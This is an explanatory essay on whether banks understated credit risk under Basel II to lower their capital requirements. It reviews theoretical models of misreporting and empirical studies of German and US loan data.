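One of the main theories of misreporting under Basel II comes from the economist Jürg Blum. Suppose a supervisor requires less capital from safe banks and relies on banks to report whether they are safe. A risky bank that wants to hold less capital will also report that it is safe, so the supervisor can't tell the two kinds apart by their reports. Losses don't reliably distinguish them either, since a safe bank can have a bad year and a risky one can have several good years. *Why 'Basel II' may need a leverage ratio restriction* (Blum, 2008) shows that if supervisors have limited ability to identify or punish dishonest banks, capital requirements that depend on reported risk may not be enough to make banks report truthfully.

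A shortage of capital aggravates the problem partly by making limited liability worth more to a bank's owners. Economists compare limited liability to a put option, the right to sell something at a fixed price, because shareholders can hand the bank's assets to its creditors instead of paying its debts in full. On a €10 loss, limited liability saves the owners €2 if they put in €8, and €4 if they put in €6.

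A weak bank is also harder to punish. If both banks lose €5 on their loans and the supervisor then finds that both understated their risk, it can take at most €3 from the bank that started with €8 and €1 from the one that started with €6. If they lose €6, the second bank has nothing left to take. The weakly capitalised bank therefore has more to gain from a low report and less to lose if caught. Mariathasan and Merrouche also suggest that such banks have more risk to hide, because older theories predict that they prefer risky assets, which require more capital.

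Blum's remedy is a leverage ratio, a minimum ratio of capital to total assets, regardless of how risky the assets are. It raises the owners' stake, which makes limited liability less valuable to them, and it leaves the supervisor something to take if the bank has lied. In the invented example, a leverage ratio of 5.5% would require €55 million of capital for €1 billion of loans. The risky bank would then save €3.4 million by claiming a risk weight of 65%, instead of €6.4 million. But a bank whose loans really deserve the 65% weight would also need €55 million, which is €3 million more than its risk requires. Money and Banking's *Courting Crisis*, a commentary on proposals to cut US capital requirements, describes the same trade-off, in which requirements based on risk are more precise but a leverage ratio is harder to game.

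### Audits and penalties

A supervisor can also investigate the reports, but it can't examine every model at every bank in depth. Prescott (2004), in *Auditing and Bank Capital Regulation*, concludes that auditors should concentrate on the banks that appear safest, because those banks hold the least capital. No bank saves capital by claiming to be riskier than it is, so a supervisor can generally believe a report of high risk, and the dishonest reports will be among those that claim low risk.

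Audits can deter a bank even if they aren't certain. With a penalty of €10 million, the bank in the example that gains €0.5 million a year would report honestly if the yearly chance of detection were a little above 5%. For the bank that gains €1.6 million, the chance would have to be above 16%. Doubling the penalty would halve both figures. A supervisor with a small staff could therefore make up for infrequent audits with heavy penalties, provided the banks could pay them.

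How heavy would they have to be? Sizova (2021), in *Banks' Next Top Model*, extends Prescott's model to calculate this. The regulator in her model can't see a bank's true probability of failure, ω. It sets a capital requirement K that rises with the probability the bank reports, and a penalty T that the bank pays if its investment fails. Without the penalty, every bank would report the lowest possible risk. To make a bank report truthfully, the regulator has to reduce the penalty as reported risk rises, so that a bank which admits to slightly more risk saves as much in expected penalties as it pays in extra capital. For a bank that cares only about its average profit, this requires

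−T′(ω) / K′(ω) = 1/ω

At a failure probability of 10%, the penalty has to change by €10 for each €1 of capital, rising to €100 at a probability of 1%. The bank pays the penalty only when its investment fails, so the rarer failures are, the larger the penalty must be to outweigh a saving the bank gets every year. Smaller penalties are enough for banks that dislike risk, and Sizova argues that a regulator who overestimates this dislike will set penalties too low.

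Large penalties for rare events have the problem Blum identified, because the event that reveals that a bank understated its risk may also leave it unable to pay the penalty.

### Choosing among models

Colliard lets the bank choose among several plausible models, because a supervisor might accept any of them. Each model has its own probabilities for the share of borrowers that will default. The bank knows which model is correct, but the regulator doesn't. Choosing a more optimistic model hurts the bank more the further that model is from the truth, because the bank has to spend time persuading its supervisor and may make bad decisions if it comes to rely on the wrong model.

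The use test and the approval process enter the theory through this cost. If the cost is high enough, every bank chooses the correct model. If it is somewhat lower, a bank lowers its risk estimates until lowering them further would cost more than it saves, so strategic understatement in Colliard's model is a matter of degree.

Leitner and Yilmaz (2016), in *Regulating a Model*, study a bank that can develop several models and show the regulator only some of them. The regulator can discover the others by monitoring the bank. More monitoring is not always better, however, because a bank that expects to be monitored develops fewer models and may then know less about its own loans.

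In principle, a regulator can overcome the bank's advantage by checking its model against later losses. Suppose an optimistic model gives losses above €3 per €100 lent a probability of 1%, and a cautious model gives them 10%. If such losses occur, the regulator has reason to doubt a bank that used the optimistic model, and can penalize it. Colliard proves that such penalties can make every bank choose the correct model, even if switching to a false one costs nothing, as long as the models' predictions differ enough. Regulators have used a version of this method for trading losses since 1996. Banks forecast their possible trading losses each day and soon find out whether they were right. A bad credit model can go undetected much longer, because a PD usually covers a whole year and defaults are scarce.

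The method fails when the models differ only about extreme losses. For example, two models may agree about ordinary years, but for a terrible year the first predicts losses of €4 per €100 lent and the second predicts €8. A bank that uses the first model holds €4 of capital per €100 lent. In ordinary years, the supervisor cannot tell from the bank's results which model is right. A loss of €8 would show that the first model was wrong, but it would also bankrupt the bank, so a fine would be pointless.

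Colliard considers several remedies for misreporting. The government could promise to rescue failing banks that had reported high risk and refuse to rescue those that had reported low risk. If it won't rescue any, it could require so much capital that even the optimistic bank survives long enough to pay a penalty, but then banks that really are safe can lend less. Or it could reward banks for reporting high risk, at public expense. If the regulator can't use penalties, its best option is to make capital requirements respond less to the reported risk. At the limit, requirements are fixed, as they were under Basel I, and banks have no reason to misreport because their reports don't affect how much capital they need.

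Colliard also disputes Blum's case for a leverage ratio. Blum's model has two types of bank and two possible levels of loss. Colliard considers a wider range of banks, and the leverage ratio then restricts the safest ones, because their risk-based requirements are the lowest. They lend less, so interest rates on loans rise. Riskier banks, which the ratio doesn't restrict, can now earn more from each extra loan, and some of them choose more optimistic models in order to lend more. This objection depends on competition between banks. When Colliard's model contains only one bank, a leverage ratio always reduces misreporting, although it may still do more harm than good by restricting a safe bank. He illustrates the effect on interest rates with invented numbers and doesn't estimate its size, so his argument shows only that a leverage ratio could backfire.

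These theories mostly take the bank's loans as given and consider only whether the bank reports their risk truthfully. But a bank that expects to get away with understating risk may also make riskier loans. Berardi and Marcelletti (2022), in *Optimal Bank Capital Requirements*, argue that regulation must address both problems together, because a supervisor may be unable to tell whether a bank's risk comes from its business or from misconduct.

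### What strategic understatement predicts

Colliard argues that if banks underestimate risk strategically, the size of the understatement should vary with what a bank gains from it. Understatement should then be greatest at weakly capitalised banks and should grow when a bank loses capital.

Understatement should also be greater for opaque borrowers. A supervisor can compare a bank's PD for a large listed company with the company's credit rating, its share price or other banks' estimates. For a small private company, the supervisor may have only the accounts the bank collected, so a low estimate is easier to defend. Honest estimates for such companies will also be less accurate, but they should err in both directions unless something else biases them downward.

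Banks should also understate risk more when doing so saves more capital. A bank has much more reason to understate a PD that determines its capital than one that doesn't. Colliard also expects banks to understate risk more on safer loans, where required capital rises fastest with the PD, provided supervisors react to the change in the PD rather than the change in the risk weight.

Weak supervision should make understatement worse, because banks can get optimistic models approved with less effort. Understatement should therefore be more common where supervisors lack independence or oversee many banks with internal models.

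Colliard also expects banks to choose more optimistic models when demand for loans is high. This is a poor test of motive, because demand is usually high in good times, when recent records contain few defaults and even honest risk estimates tend to be too low. He predicts that if regulators raise the leverage ratio, banks that it doesn't restrict will lower their risk estimates. This is a better test, because it is hard to think of an honest reason why they would.

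A researcher who compares strong and weak banks can still miss strategic understatement. In the invented example, only the bank with scarce capital understates its risk, because the chance of detection is 10%. If the chance were 20%, both banks would report honestly. If it were 3%, both would claim a risk weight of 65%, and the researcher would find no difference between them.

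## Reported and actual defaults on German corporate loans

German supervisors approved internal models one portfolio at a time, so during the transition a bank reported some probabilities of default (PDs) that determined its capital requirements and others that did not. Behn and colleagues (*Journal of Finance*, 2022) compared the two sets of PDs with each other and with the defaults that followed. They make a strong case that banks understated risk on loans where doing so lowered their capital requirements. Their case that the banks knew this is weaker because it depends largely on interest rates that the researchers had to infer.

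### Two sets of loans at the same banks

The data come from the credit register of the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank. Every quarter, banks report on each company that owes them at least €1.5 million, and the register treats everything a company owes one bank as a single loan. Since 2008 the reports have included the PD, the risk weight, the collateral, any losses, and the approach that determines the loan's capital requirement.

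Banks had to supply PDs even for portfolios still awaiting approval, because supervisors needed them to judge the models. Behn and colleagues use these PDs as a benchmark. The benchmark isn't perfectly neutral, since a bank that wants approval has a reason to make its models look accurate, but a low PD on a loan in these portfolios did not reduce the bank's capital requirement.

The study covers 45 banks from 2008 to 2012. It uses one reading a year because banks rarely revise a PD unless they lend the company more money. The sample has 237,985 yearly observations of loans under the internal-ratings approach and 59,000 of loans still under the standardised approach. In 2008, about 51,000 loans were under the internal-ratings approach and 15,000 had yet to move to it. By 2012, only 9,000 had yet to move.

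When a portfolio was approved, its PDs still dated from the waiting period. The study therefore reclassifies a loan only once the portfolio has been approved and the bank has lent the company more, which requires the bank to reassess the company. It counts any increase of at least 50% in the amount owed as a new loan.

### Five years of estimates and outcomes

Over the whole period, banks' average estimated probability of default (PD) was 1.8% on their internal-ratings loans and 2.6% on their standardised loans. However, borrowers defaulted on more of the internal-ratings loans within a year of the estimate (2.6%) than of the standardised loans (2.2%).

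| Year | Internal-ratings loans: average PD | Default rate | Standardised loans: average PD | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 1.53% | 3.05% | 2.65% | 2.57% |
| 2009 | 1.93% | 2.89% | 2.92% | 2.48% |
| 2010 | 1.99% | 2.30% | 2.64% | 1.73% |
| 2011 | 1.74% | 2.51% | 2.39% | 1.88% |
| 2012 | 1.60% | 2.13% | 2.37% | 1.93% |

The German economy shrank until early 2009 and then recovered, so honestly estimated PDs should have been too low at first and too high later. The standardised PDs roughly fit this pattern, as they were about right in 2008 and too high in every later year. The internal-ratings PDs were too low in all five years. The downturn probably made their shortfall worse, since it narrowed from 1.5 percentage points in 2008 to 0.3 in 2010. But it widened again to 0.8 in 2011, when the economy was growing.

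The average shortfall was 0.8 percentage points. A 2016 draft by Behn and colleagues put it between 0.5 and 1. The standardised PDs were 0.45 points too high on average, which accounts for about a third of the difference in accuracy between the two sets of loans.

Loan losses are harder to compare because the register records only the first write-off, when a loan goes bad, and has no loss figure for about a third of the defaulted loans. Recorded losses were almost the same for both sets, at 0.51% of internal-ratings loans and 0.49% of standardised ones. After including the corrections that banks later make for whole portfolios, Behn and colleagues find that loss rates were 0.64 to 0.78 percentage points higher on internal-ratings portfolios.

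A 2013 European Central Bank review supports the idea that the early write-offs were too small. After the review, 25 German banks had to set aside about €3 billion more for bad corporate loans, or 0.5% of their corporate lending. Banks with a larger share of internal-ratings loans tended to need bigger corrections, but the correlation was modest (0.33).

### The same company at two banks

The averages mix different companies, so the study also examines companies that borrowed from at least two of the 45 banks. One bank may hold its loan to a company in an approved portfolio, while another bank's loan to the same company is in a portfolio awaiting approval. Only the first bank saves capital by reporting a low PD.

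The authors estimate the equation

log PD = company effect + bank effect + δ × D + loan characteristics + error

where D is 1 for an internal-ratings loan and 0 for a standardised one. They estimate a separate company effect for each company in each year, which removes anything that made the company safe or risky at the time. The bank effect, also separate for each year, removes a bank's general optimism or caution. They can include it because the same bank had loans of both kinds. The loan characteristics are its size, its collateral, and whether the bank was the company's main lender. What remains, δ, is the difference associated with the capital rules.

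The estimate of δ is −0.345 without the bank effects and −0.248 with them. Since the equation uses logarithms, the proportional difference in the PD is e^δ − 1, so the PD was roughly 29% lower by the first estimate and 22% lower by the second. Risk weights were 5 to 7 percentage points lower, after allowing for collateral.

This comparison does not use default rates, because cross-default clauses give both lenders the same outcome. By itself, it therefore shows that the capital rules were associated with lower PDs, but not that the lower PDs were wrong. The default rates in the table provide the evidence that they were wrong. A minor weakness of the comparison is that banks leave PDs unchanged for long periods, so two estimates reported in the same year may date from different years.

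### Where the understatement was greatest

If banks lowered PDs to save capital, they should have lowered them most where doing so saved the most capital. In the quarter of internal-ratings loans with the lowest reported PDs, the average PD was 0.06% and the actual default rate was 0.53%. On Moody's rating scale, the first figure corresponds to Aa3 and the second to Ba1, which is seven steps lower and below investment grade.

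| Reported PD | Default rate as a multiple of reported PD | Capital per €100, from reported PDs | Capital per €100, from actual defaults | Unsecured lending | Capital shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.12% | almost 10 | €1.9 | €6.1 | €580 billion | €24.4 billion |
| 0.12 to 0.39% | 4.5 | €3.9 | €7.8 | €147 billion | €5.7 billion |
| 0.39 to 1.14% | 2.7 | €6.7 | €9.4 | €121 billion | €3.4 billion |
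| Above 1.14% | 1.2 | €13.5 | €14.3 | €156 billion | €1.2 billion |

The reported PDs implied a capital requirement of €45.6 billion for the unsecured part of these loans. Actual default rates would have implied €80.3 billion, which is €34.7 billion (76%) more. The loans that banks reported as safest account for 70% of this shortfall. They had the largest errors, fell on the steepest part of the capital formula, and made up more than half of the unsecured lending.

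However, honest mistakes would also produce some of this pattern, because risky companies that a bank mistakes for safe ones end up in the group with the lowest reported PD. If a bank rates 1,000 companies with a true PD of 0.05% and 1,000 with a true PD of 1%, and puts a tenth of each kind into the wrong group, the group it reports at 0.05% will default at a rate of 0.145%, nearly three times the reported PD. The group it reports at 1% will default at a rate of 0.905%, slightly less than reported.

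Random mistakes can't explain everything in the table. In the invented example the bank's PDs are right on average, whereas in Germany even the riskiest group defaulted more often than the banks' reported PDs implied. Another test, less exposed to random mistakes, ranked companies from safest to riskiest by the average PD that all their lenders gave them when they first appeared in the data, which dilutes any one bank's mistake. Understatement was still greater for safer companies, but only mildly. It was about 6.8% larger for a company a quarter of the way up the ranking than for one three quarters of the way up.

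The estimate of €34.7 billion may be too high for a similar reason. In the invented example, applying the capital formula to the lowest group's default rate of 0.145% gives €3.11 of capital per €100 lent. Applying it to each company's true PD gives €2.29, because required capital rises less steeply at higher PDs. If the lowest group in Germany also contained a few risky companies among many safe ones, the true shortfall was smaller than the estimate.

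### Banks with more and less capital

Weakly capitalised banks reported lower PDs, as the theory of strategic understatement predicts. This comparison again uses PDs for the same company in the same year, but it covers only internal-ratings loans, so the order in which supervisors approved portfolios can't affect the result. A bank with a capital ratio one percentage point higher reported a PD about 2% higher. At that rate, a company given a PD of 0.42% by a bank with a 15% capital ratio would be given about 0.38% by a bank with a 10% ratio.

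Banks with capital ratios up to 9.9% understated PDs the most relative to actual defaults. The understatement was smaller at banks with ratios between 9.9% and 16.7%, and banks above 16.7% reported more risk than materialised. It is not obvious why honest errors would change direction as capital ratios rise, although the groups lent to different borrowers.

The true connection may be stronger than estimated, because low PDs raise a bank's capital ratio and make some banks that understated risk look well capitalised.

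However, nobody assigned capital ratios to these banks at random, and cautious managers might both hold plenty of capital and report high PDs. The paper can't remove such differences with bank effects, because a bank has only one capital ratio in a given year and the bank effect would absorb it. The test includes almost 90,000 loan observations, but they come from at most 45 banks whose capital changes slowly. The paper treats each bank's five years as independent, which probably makes the estimate look more precise than it is.

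Banks that earned more of their income from activities other than lending also reported higher PDs for the same companies. This fits the strategic view too, since capital requirements for loans matter less to such banks. Larger banks also reported higher PDs. The paper makes no firm prediction about size, because a large bank can spend more on tuning its models but may also have other ways of saving capital, such as its estimates of loss given default or trading risk.

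### What interest rates say about knowledge

Interest rates averaged 8.8% on internal-ratings loans and 7.9% on standardised ones, although a bank that believed its own low PDs should have charged correspondingly little on the internal-ratings loans. For the same company in the same year, the internal-ratings loan cost 1 percentage point more, or 2 points more when Behn and colleagues allowed for differences between banks. They conclude that the banks knew of the risk and did not report it, which would mean that the use test had failed in its main purpose.

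The register contains no interest rates, so the researchers estimated them. They used the quarterly loan balances to work out how each company was repaying its loans, then combined this with the total interest it paid, taken from a Bundesbank database of company accounts, to calculate a rate for each loan. The estimates closely matched the actual rates in a small sample where both were available. But the method worked for only 11,759 observations, about 4% of the total, and the same-company comparison has just 1,677.

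The gaps in interest rates, of 1 or 2 percentage points, are also suspiciously large. On the earlier €10 million loan, with a reported PD of 0.38% and a true one of 0.54%, an extra €7,200 a year, or 0.07 percentage points, would cover the difference in expected losses. Most of the gap must come from something else, such as the terms of the loan, the bank's bargaining power, or errors in the reconstructed rates.

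A bank that expects to lose more in a default could also charge a higher rate while honestly reporting a low PD. The study controls for collateral, which should remove some of this effect, but it also finds that internal-ratings portfolios had higher final losses, so lower expected recoveries may still explain part of the higher rates.

Internal-ratings loans had more defaults than the other loans in every year. This answers another objection, that banks might have charged more for them because their defaults come in clusters, with few in good years and very many in bad ones. If that were the reason, these loans should have had fewer defaults than the others in the good years.

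The higher interest rates were no substitute for capital, whatever the reason for them. Interest income protects depositors only if the bank keeps it, and the banks with internal models paid out 40% of their profits to shareholders during these years. As a group, banks that used only the standardised approach kept all their profits and raised new capital.

The interest rates are evidence against the idea that banks believed their low PDs and priced loans accordingly, but they are much weaker evidence that any bank had a second, higher PD in mind.

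### Old loans and new loans

The crudest way for a bank to save capital would be to lower a company's PD as soon as it began to affect the capital requirement. The study tested for this in 7,685 observations of lending relationships that moved from the standardised to the internal-ratings approach. Within the same relationship, the PD fell by 2% or rose by 5% after the move, depending on the controls. Neither change was statistically different from zero, and the estimates are precise enough to rule out a fall of 22%. The study describes this result as unsurprising, because a systematic drop just after approval would have caught the supervisor's attention.

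If banks did not cut PDs on existing loans, the understatement had to enter some other way. In what they call the cohort test, the researchers compared internal-ratings loans that banks made in 2006, the year before the reform, with those made in 2007, the year after it took effect. They calculated each loan's PD error by subtracting the reported PD from 1 if the loan defaulted within the next year, or from 0 if it did not. The average error shows how far PDs fell short of default rates.

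The shortfall was about 0.8 percentage points larger for the 2007 loans when measured in 2009, and about 1 point larger in 2010. The result held in comparisons of loans made by the same bank. All these loans were under the internal-ratings approach by the time of the measurement, so a difference between approved and waiting portfolios can't have caused the larger shortfall.

However, loans from 2007 could also have been worse because banks made them just before the financial crisis, when lending was easy, and because loans from 2006 had already survived a year longer. The paper checks this by repeating the test on standardised loans, which went through the same years, and finds no significant difference between the two cohorts. The check is not very informative for 2009, because the estimate is so imprecise that the gap could be as large as the one among internal-ratings loans. It is more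 convincing for 2010, at least in comparisons of loans from the same bank.

The bank wasn't free to change its model, but Behn and colleagues suggest that PDs on new loans could still be too low because of the judgements that loan officers put into it. If a loan officer hears that a company is about to lose its largest customer and leaves this out, the approved model produces a lower PD without any change to the model itself. A supervisor would find this very hard to detect, especially with a new borrower that has no earlier rating at the bank.

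The two tests are in some tension. The paper reclassifies a loan only after the bank has lent the company more money, so the relationships that switched had also been freshly assessed, yet their PDs did not fall. Both results could hold if the understatement was mainly on loans to new customers. The cohort test can't confirm this, because it combines new customers with old ones that borrowed more.

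### Other explanations

#### The order of approval

Banks wanted to switch to internal ratings first for the portfolios where this would save the most capital. If these portfolios had contained safer borrowers, the low PDs would have been correct, but the internal-ratings loans defaulted more often than the others. A more serious possibility is that banks put forward the portfolios whose models happened to be too optimistic. Regulators would then have approved models that were already biased, and the capital rules need not have changed how banks assessed borrowers.

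According to the paper, banks would have found it difficult to select biased models, because supervisors checked each model's record before approving it. The approved models were better than those awaiting approval at separating companies that defaulted from those that did not. This is only partial evidence against selection, since a model can rank companies well and still set every probability of default too low. The cohort test is better evidence, because selecting biased models should have affected old loans as much as new ones, and old loans were affected less.

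A subtler kind of selection fits more of the evidence. Supervisors usually judge a model by comparing a portfolio's average PD with its average default rate. A bank could therefore favour a model that understated the PDs of safe companies and overstated those of risky ones. The average would be right, but the bank would need less capital, because required capital rises fastest with PD for safe companies. The authors accept that this may have happened, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the PDs were not right on average.

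#### The winner's curse

The winner's curse, in which the most optimistic lender gets the business, is harder to dismiss. Basel II may have strengthened it, since a bank with an optimistic model now needed less capital for a loan and could make a better offer. Around the time of the reform, lending grew about 9% more at banks that adopted internal models than at other banks, and the growth was strongest for companies with low PDs. Within the adopting banks, loans in approved portfolios grew about 8% more than loans in portfolios still awaiting approval.

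This explanation does not require dishonesty, and it predicts the pattern found in the tests of old and new loans, where PDs were too low on new business and unchanged on existing loans. Behn and colleagues say they cannot rule out that it contributed, but they argue that the interest rates show banks were aware of the risk. The rates are more useful for testing this explanation than for measuring what a bank believed about a company's PD, because a bank that wins a borrower by being too optimistic should offer a low rate, and these banks charged more.

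The capital test is also awkward for the winner's curse, unless the optimistic lenders had grown so quickly that they ran short of capital.

#### Rigid rules

Banks may have had too little freedom in setting PDs rather than too much, because they had to use approved models and could not override them often. Interest rates might have tracked risk better than PDs did simply because banks could change rates at will.

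If rigid rules were the problem, the advanced version of the internal-ratings approach, which gives banks more discretion than the foundation version, should have done better. Instead, loans under the advanced version in the study tended to have lower risk weights but higher losses. But these are comparisons of averages, and the differences mostly lose statistical significance with controls for the company and the bank.

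The comparison is even less clear for PDs alone. The shortfall was larger under the advanced version in 2008, similar in 2009, and larger under the foundation version from 2010 to 2012. This is perhaps unsurprising, because the advanced version gives banks extra freedom over the other inputs, not over PDs. The authors suggest that banks using the advanced version may have preferred to understate their losses given default, where errors are harder to detect.

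Rigid rules might well explain part of the large shortfall in 2008, when banks were using approved models in a sudden recession. But they don't explain why weakly capitalised banks reported lower default probabilities than well-capitalised ones for the same company, since both had to follow the same rules.

#### Supervisory tolerance

Supervisors may have seen the understatement and allowed it, to encourage banks to adopt internal models and keep lending. The Basel Committee intended a small reduction in capital requirements. For the standardised loans in the sample, the internal-ratings formula would have reduced the average risk weight from 61.6% to 59.0%. The average for loans under the internal-ratings approach was 49.0%, so if the relief was deliberate, it was much larger than the Committee intended.

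Behn and colleagues reply that regulators' later speeches and reforms suggest the understatement surprised and displeased them. In 2014, for example, Jens Weidmann, then president of the Bundesbank, called for giving banks less leeway in how they weight risk. This is some evidence, but regulators who had tolerated the practice before 2012 would have been very unlikely to say so afterwards.

The paper also considers whether banks had captured their supervisors, meaning that the supervisors served the banks' interests. Large banks gained most from the reform, which is consistent with capture, but among the banks with internal models, the larger ones understated PDs less, which is evidence against it. Overstretched supervisors would explain the evidence equally well. German supervisors had hundreds of models to check and examined them one at a time, so they had far fewer defaults to go on than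 researchers who pooled all the banks. They also didn't see the interest rates on the loans.

Supervisors watch internal models especially closely because banks have leeway in building them, as Schlam and Woyand (2023) explain in *Kreditrisikomodelle von Banken*, a research brief for the Bundesbank. But it is much harder to prove that a bank has used this leeway to save capital than to know that the leeway exists.

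### Other research on the same loans

Berg and Koziol (2017), in *An analysis of the consistency of banks' internal ratings*, used the same register to study 40 banks and 17,000 companies from 2008 to 2012. They found large disagreements between banks about the same borrower's risk, but only 5% of the variation came from some banks' estimates being consistently higher or lower than others'. Using the average of all banks' risk weights would have changed the capital ratios of the ten largest banks by at most a tenth, or about one percentage point.

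Behn and colleagues count Berg and Koziol's study among those that confirm their own findings, but it compares banks with each other rather than with actual defaults, so it would not detect an understatement that all banks shared. Its results suggest that a bank's general tendency to report high or low PDs explains little of its disagreement with other lenders about any one company. Much of that disagreement could therefore reflect honest differences of opinion, which could produce a winner's curse.

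Abbassi and Schmidt (2018), in *A comprehensive view on risk reporting*, come closer to testing the motive. They examined whether a bank's PDs depended on the risk of the securities and other assets it held for trading, which has nothing to do with the borrower. These assets require capital too, so a bank with more trading risk has more reason to save capital on its loans. Across 38 banks and 17,339 companies, a bank whose trading risk was one standard deviation higher reported PDs 0.03 percentage points lower, enough to reduce risk weights by 3.57 points.

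The effect was stronger at the quarter of banks with the least capital, and for companies that outsiders knew little about. It appeared only at banks using the advanced version of the internal-ratings approach, although banks estimate PDs themselves under both versions. Abbassi and Schmidt suggest that banks inclined to use their discretion may have chosen the version that gave them more. Like Behn and colleagues, they think banks were using discretion the rules allowed, not abusing their models.

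These studies draw on overlapping data, so they can't replace a test in another country or period. They all centre on the same few years, which include a financial crisis, and on relatively large loans by a few dozen German banks.

The interest-rate test would be the easiest to repeat. A Bundesbank chart compares PDs from internal models in 2019, 2020 and 2021 with interest rates from AnaCredit, the euro area's loan register. Banks report these rates directly, so researchers would no longer have to reconstruct them from company accounts. The same-company comparison would be harder to repeat because it requires banks that still have many portfolios awaiting approval.

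## Estimates for the same borrower by banks with more and less capital

If banks understate risk strategically, those short of capital should report lower probabilities of default (PDs) than other banks lending to the same company. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, found this pattern in large US loans. They compared banks only with each other, so their results can't show which banks' estimates were accurate.

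### One loan, several estimates

In a syndicated loan, several banks lend to a company under a single contract. One of them, the agent, arranges the loan and normally sets the initial interest rate. Each bank takes a share of the loan and bears the same share of any loss.

US regulators collect data on syndicated loans of $20 million or more that at least three supervised institutions share. Since 2009, banks adopting Basel II have had to report their own risk estimates for these loans every quarter. The 2014 draft by Plosser and Santos uses 15 banks' reports from 2010 to 2013, which cover 14,870 loans and credit lines to 7,569 borrowers. The banks had average assets of almost $2 trillion, and many were foreign.

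For each loan and quarter, the study takes the median of the reported PDs and subtracts it from each bank's own figure:

deviation = bank's PD − median PD for the loan

If three banks report 0.5%, 0.7% and 1.0%, their deviations from the median are −0.2, 0 and +0.3 percentage points. With only two banks, the median is halfway between their estimates, so each deviates from it by half the gap. The comparison excludes loans that only one bank reports.

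The most optimistic bank's estimated probabilities of default (PDs) were on average 25% below the median, and the most cautious bank's were 69% above it. In percentage points, the averages ranged from 0.32 below to 0.47 above, for loans with a median PD of 0.7%. If banks disagreed only by chance, each bank's deviations would average roughly zero over its hundreds of loans.

### Lower capital, lower estimates

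The study measures capital by the Tier 1 ratio, core capital (mainly equity) divided by risk-weighted assets. After controlling for a bank's size, its profitability and whether it was foreign, a Tier 1 ratio one percentage point lower was associated with reported PDs about 0.07 percentage points lower, relative to the median. This is about 3% of the sample's average PD of 2.5%, close to the 2% per point in the German data.

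The difference hardly matters on one loan, but it adds up over a portfolio. When Plosser and Santos averaged the deviations over all of a bank's syndicated loans, the gap between banks with little capital and banks with plenty reached about one percentage point. The draft estimates that this could change a bank's risk-weighted assets by as much as 33%, while their later slides put the maximum at 20%. For a loan with the sample's average loss given default (LGD) and maturity, a bank would reduce its required capital by roughly 20% by reporting a PD of 0.8% instead of 1.5%.

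For each percentage point of capital, the deviation changed by 0.08 points for private companies and 0.04 for publicly traded ones. The strategic view predicts this stronger link with capital for opaque borrowers. The link was also stronger for credit already drawn and for a bank's largest loans, where a low PD saves more capital.

LGDs, however, had no clear relation to capital. This is hard to explain if banks lowered their estimates to save capital, because required capital is proportional to the LGD, so lowering it would also have worked. Plosser and Santos suggest that banks have more choice over what goes into a PD model, which draws on many more companies. They also argue that a cut in the PD from 1.5% to 0.5% is less noticeable than a cut in the LGD from 36% to 12%. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the two cuts reduce the expected loss equally but the LGD cut saves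 more capital. Lowering the LGD to about 24% would save as much capital as the PD cut.

### Boldness, choosiness and poor skill

Low capital and low PDs could both come from bold managers, who might run a bank with little capital and also be optimistic about its borrowers. To test this, Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself over time. When a bank's Tier 1 ratio fell by one point relative to other banks, the average deviation of its portfolio fell by about 0.05 points, less than the 0.075 points found in the comparison between banks. A lasting attitude to risk can't produce a change within the same bank. But lasting differences between banks, whatever their cause, explain much of the variation. Including them in the equation raised the share it explained from 33% to 78%.

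A bank with little capital might also be choosy, joining only those syndicates where it thinks the borrower is safer than other banks believe, which is a version of the winner's curse. The researchers measured choosiness by the share of all syndicated loans in which a bank took part. Choosier banks did report lower PDs, but allowing for this left the link with capital practically unchanged. The link was even stronger, at 0.11 points, for new loans where the bank was the agent. An agent is less free to choose its loans because it wants the fees and the relationship with the borrower. But it may have won the job by being more optimistic than rival banks, which makes this second test less convincing.

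Poor skill might also explain the low estimates, since a badly run bank might have both little capital and bad models. Plosser and Santos reply that poor skill would make PDs inaccurate, not low. That is true unless the bank also lends selectively. A bank with an erratic model will often overestimate risk and often underestimate it, and if it lends mainly when it underestimates risk, the PDs on its books will be too low. Comparing each bank with itself over time is better evidence against this explanation, because a bank's competence is unlikely to rise and fall with its capital from one quarter to the next.

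The researchers also considered whether low PDs could affect capital, rather than the reverse. As in Germany, low PDs raise a bank's capital ratio, which works against the finding. Learning from losses also works against it, because a bank that loses money and discovers its borrowers are riskier than it thought should raise its PDs as its capital falls.

Two other explanations are harder to exclude. An optimistic bank may have lent so much that its capital ratio fell, or a supervisor may have made a weak bank raise capital and correct its models at the same time. Either would make a bank's PDs and capital move together, even if the bank was not trying to save capital.

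### What loan prices add

Plosser and Santos matched 4,683 loans to a commercial database of loan terms to see how closely interest rates followed the reported PDs. This gave them the actual rates, which the German researchers had to reconstruct. For each of the eight agent banks with enough loans, Plosser and Santos estimated how well the PD, together with features such as the loan's size and maturity, explained the rate.

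The equation explained interest rates less well at weakly capitalised banks. These banks also charged higher rates for the same reported PD, as one would expect if their PDs were too low. The researchers conclude that weakly capitalised banks used information in their pricing that they left out of their PDs. Boldness wouldn't explain this, since a bold bank has no reason to leave information out of its PDs.

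But eight banks is a small sample, and the two whose rates the equation explained best had only 61 and 82 loans. With so few loans and so many variables, an equation can fit well by chance. The study therefore also sorted the loans into ten groups of similar size by the agent's capital. On average, the equation explained 47% of the variation in interest rates in the five groups with the least capital and 56% in the five with the most. This is the same pattern, but with weaker statistical support. Poor modelling skill could also explain it, because a bad model would explain prices badly even if the bank did not want to understate risk.

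### Banks whose estimates did not yet count

Before a US bank could use its own estimates to set its capital requirement, it had to complete a trial period called the parallel run. During the trial, it calculated the requirement from its own estimates, but the older rules still determined how much capital it needed. Plosser and Santos's sample includes banks in the trial and banks that already had approval. *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?* (Firestone and Rezende, 2013) reports that no US bank had finished the trial by October 2013, just after Plosser and Santos's sample ends. The approved banks must therefore have been foreign, and the American banks' estimated probabilities of default (PDs) did not affect their capital requirements at any point in the study.

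A bank in the trial could not raise its official capital ratio by reporting low probabilities of default, so the ratio is a cleaner measure of how scarce its capital was.

Plosser and Santos report in their slides that the link between capital and risk estimates holds separately among the trial banks and among the approved banks. They argue that a bank in the trial would understate risk because it already wants models that will require little capital later. This is plausible, since a bank may have to use a model for years, and Firestone and Rezende note that regulators and investors also used the Basel II figures to judge banks.

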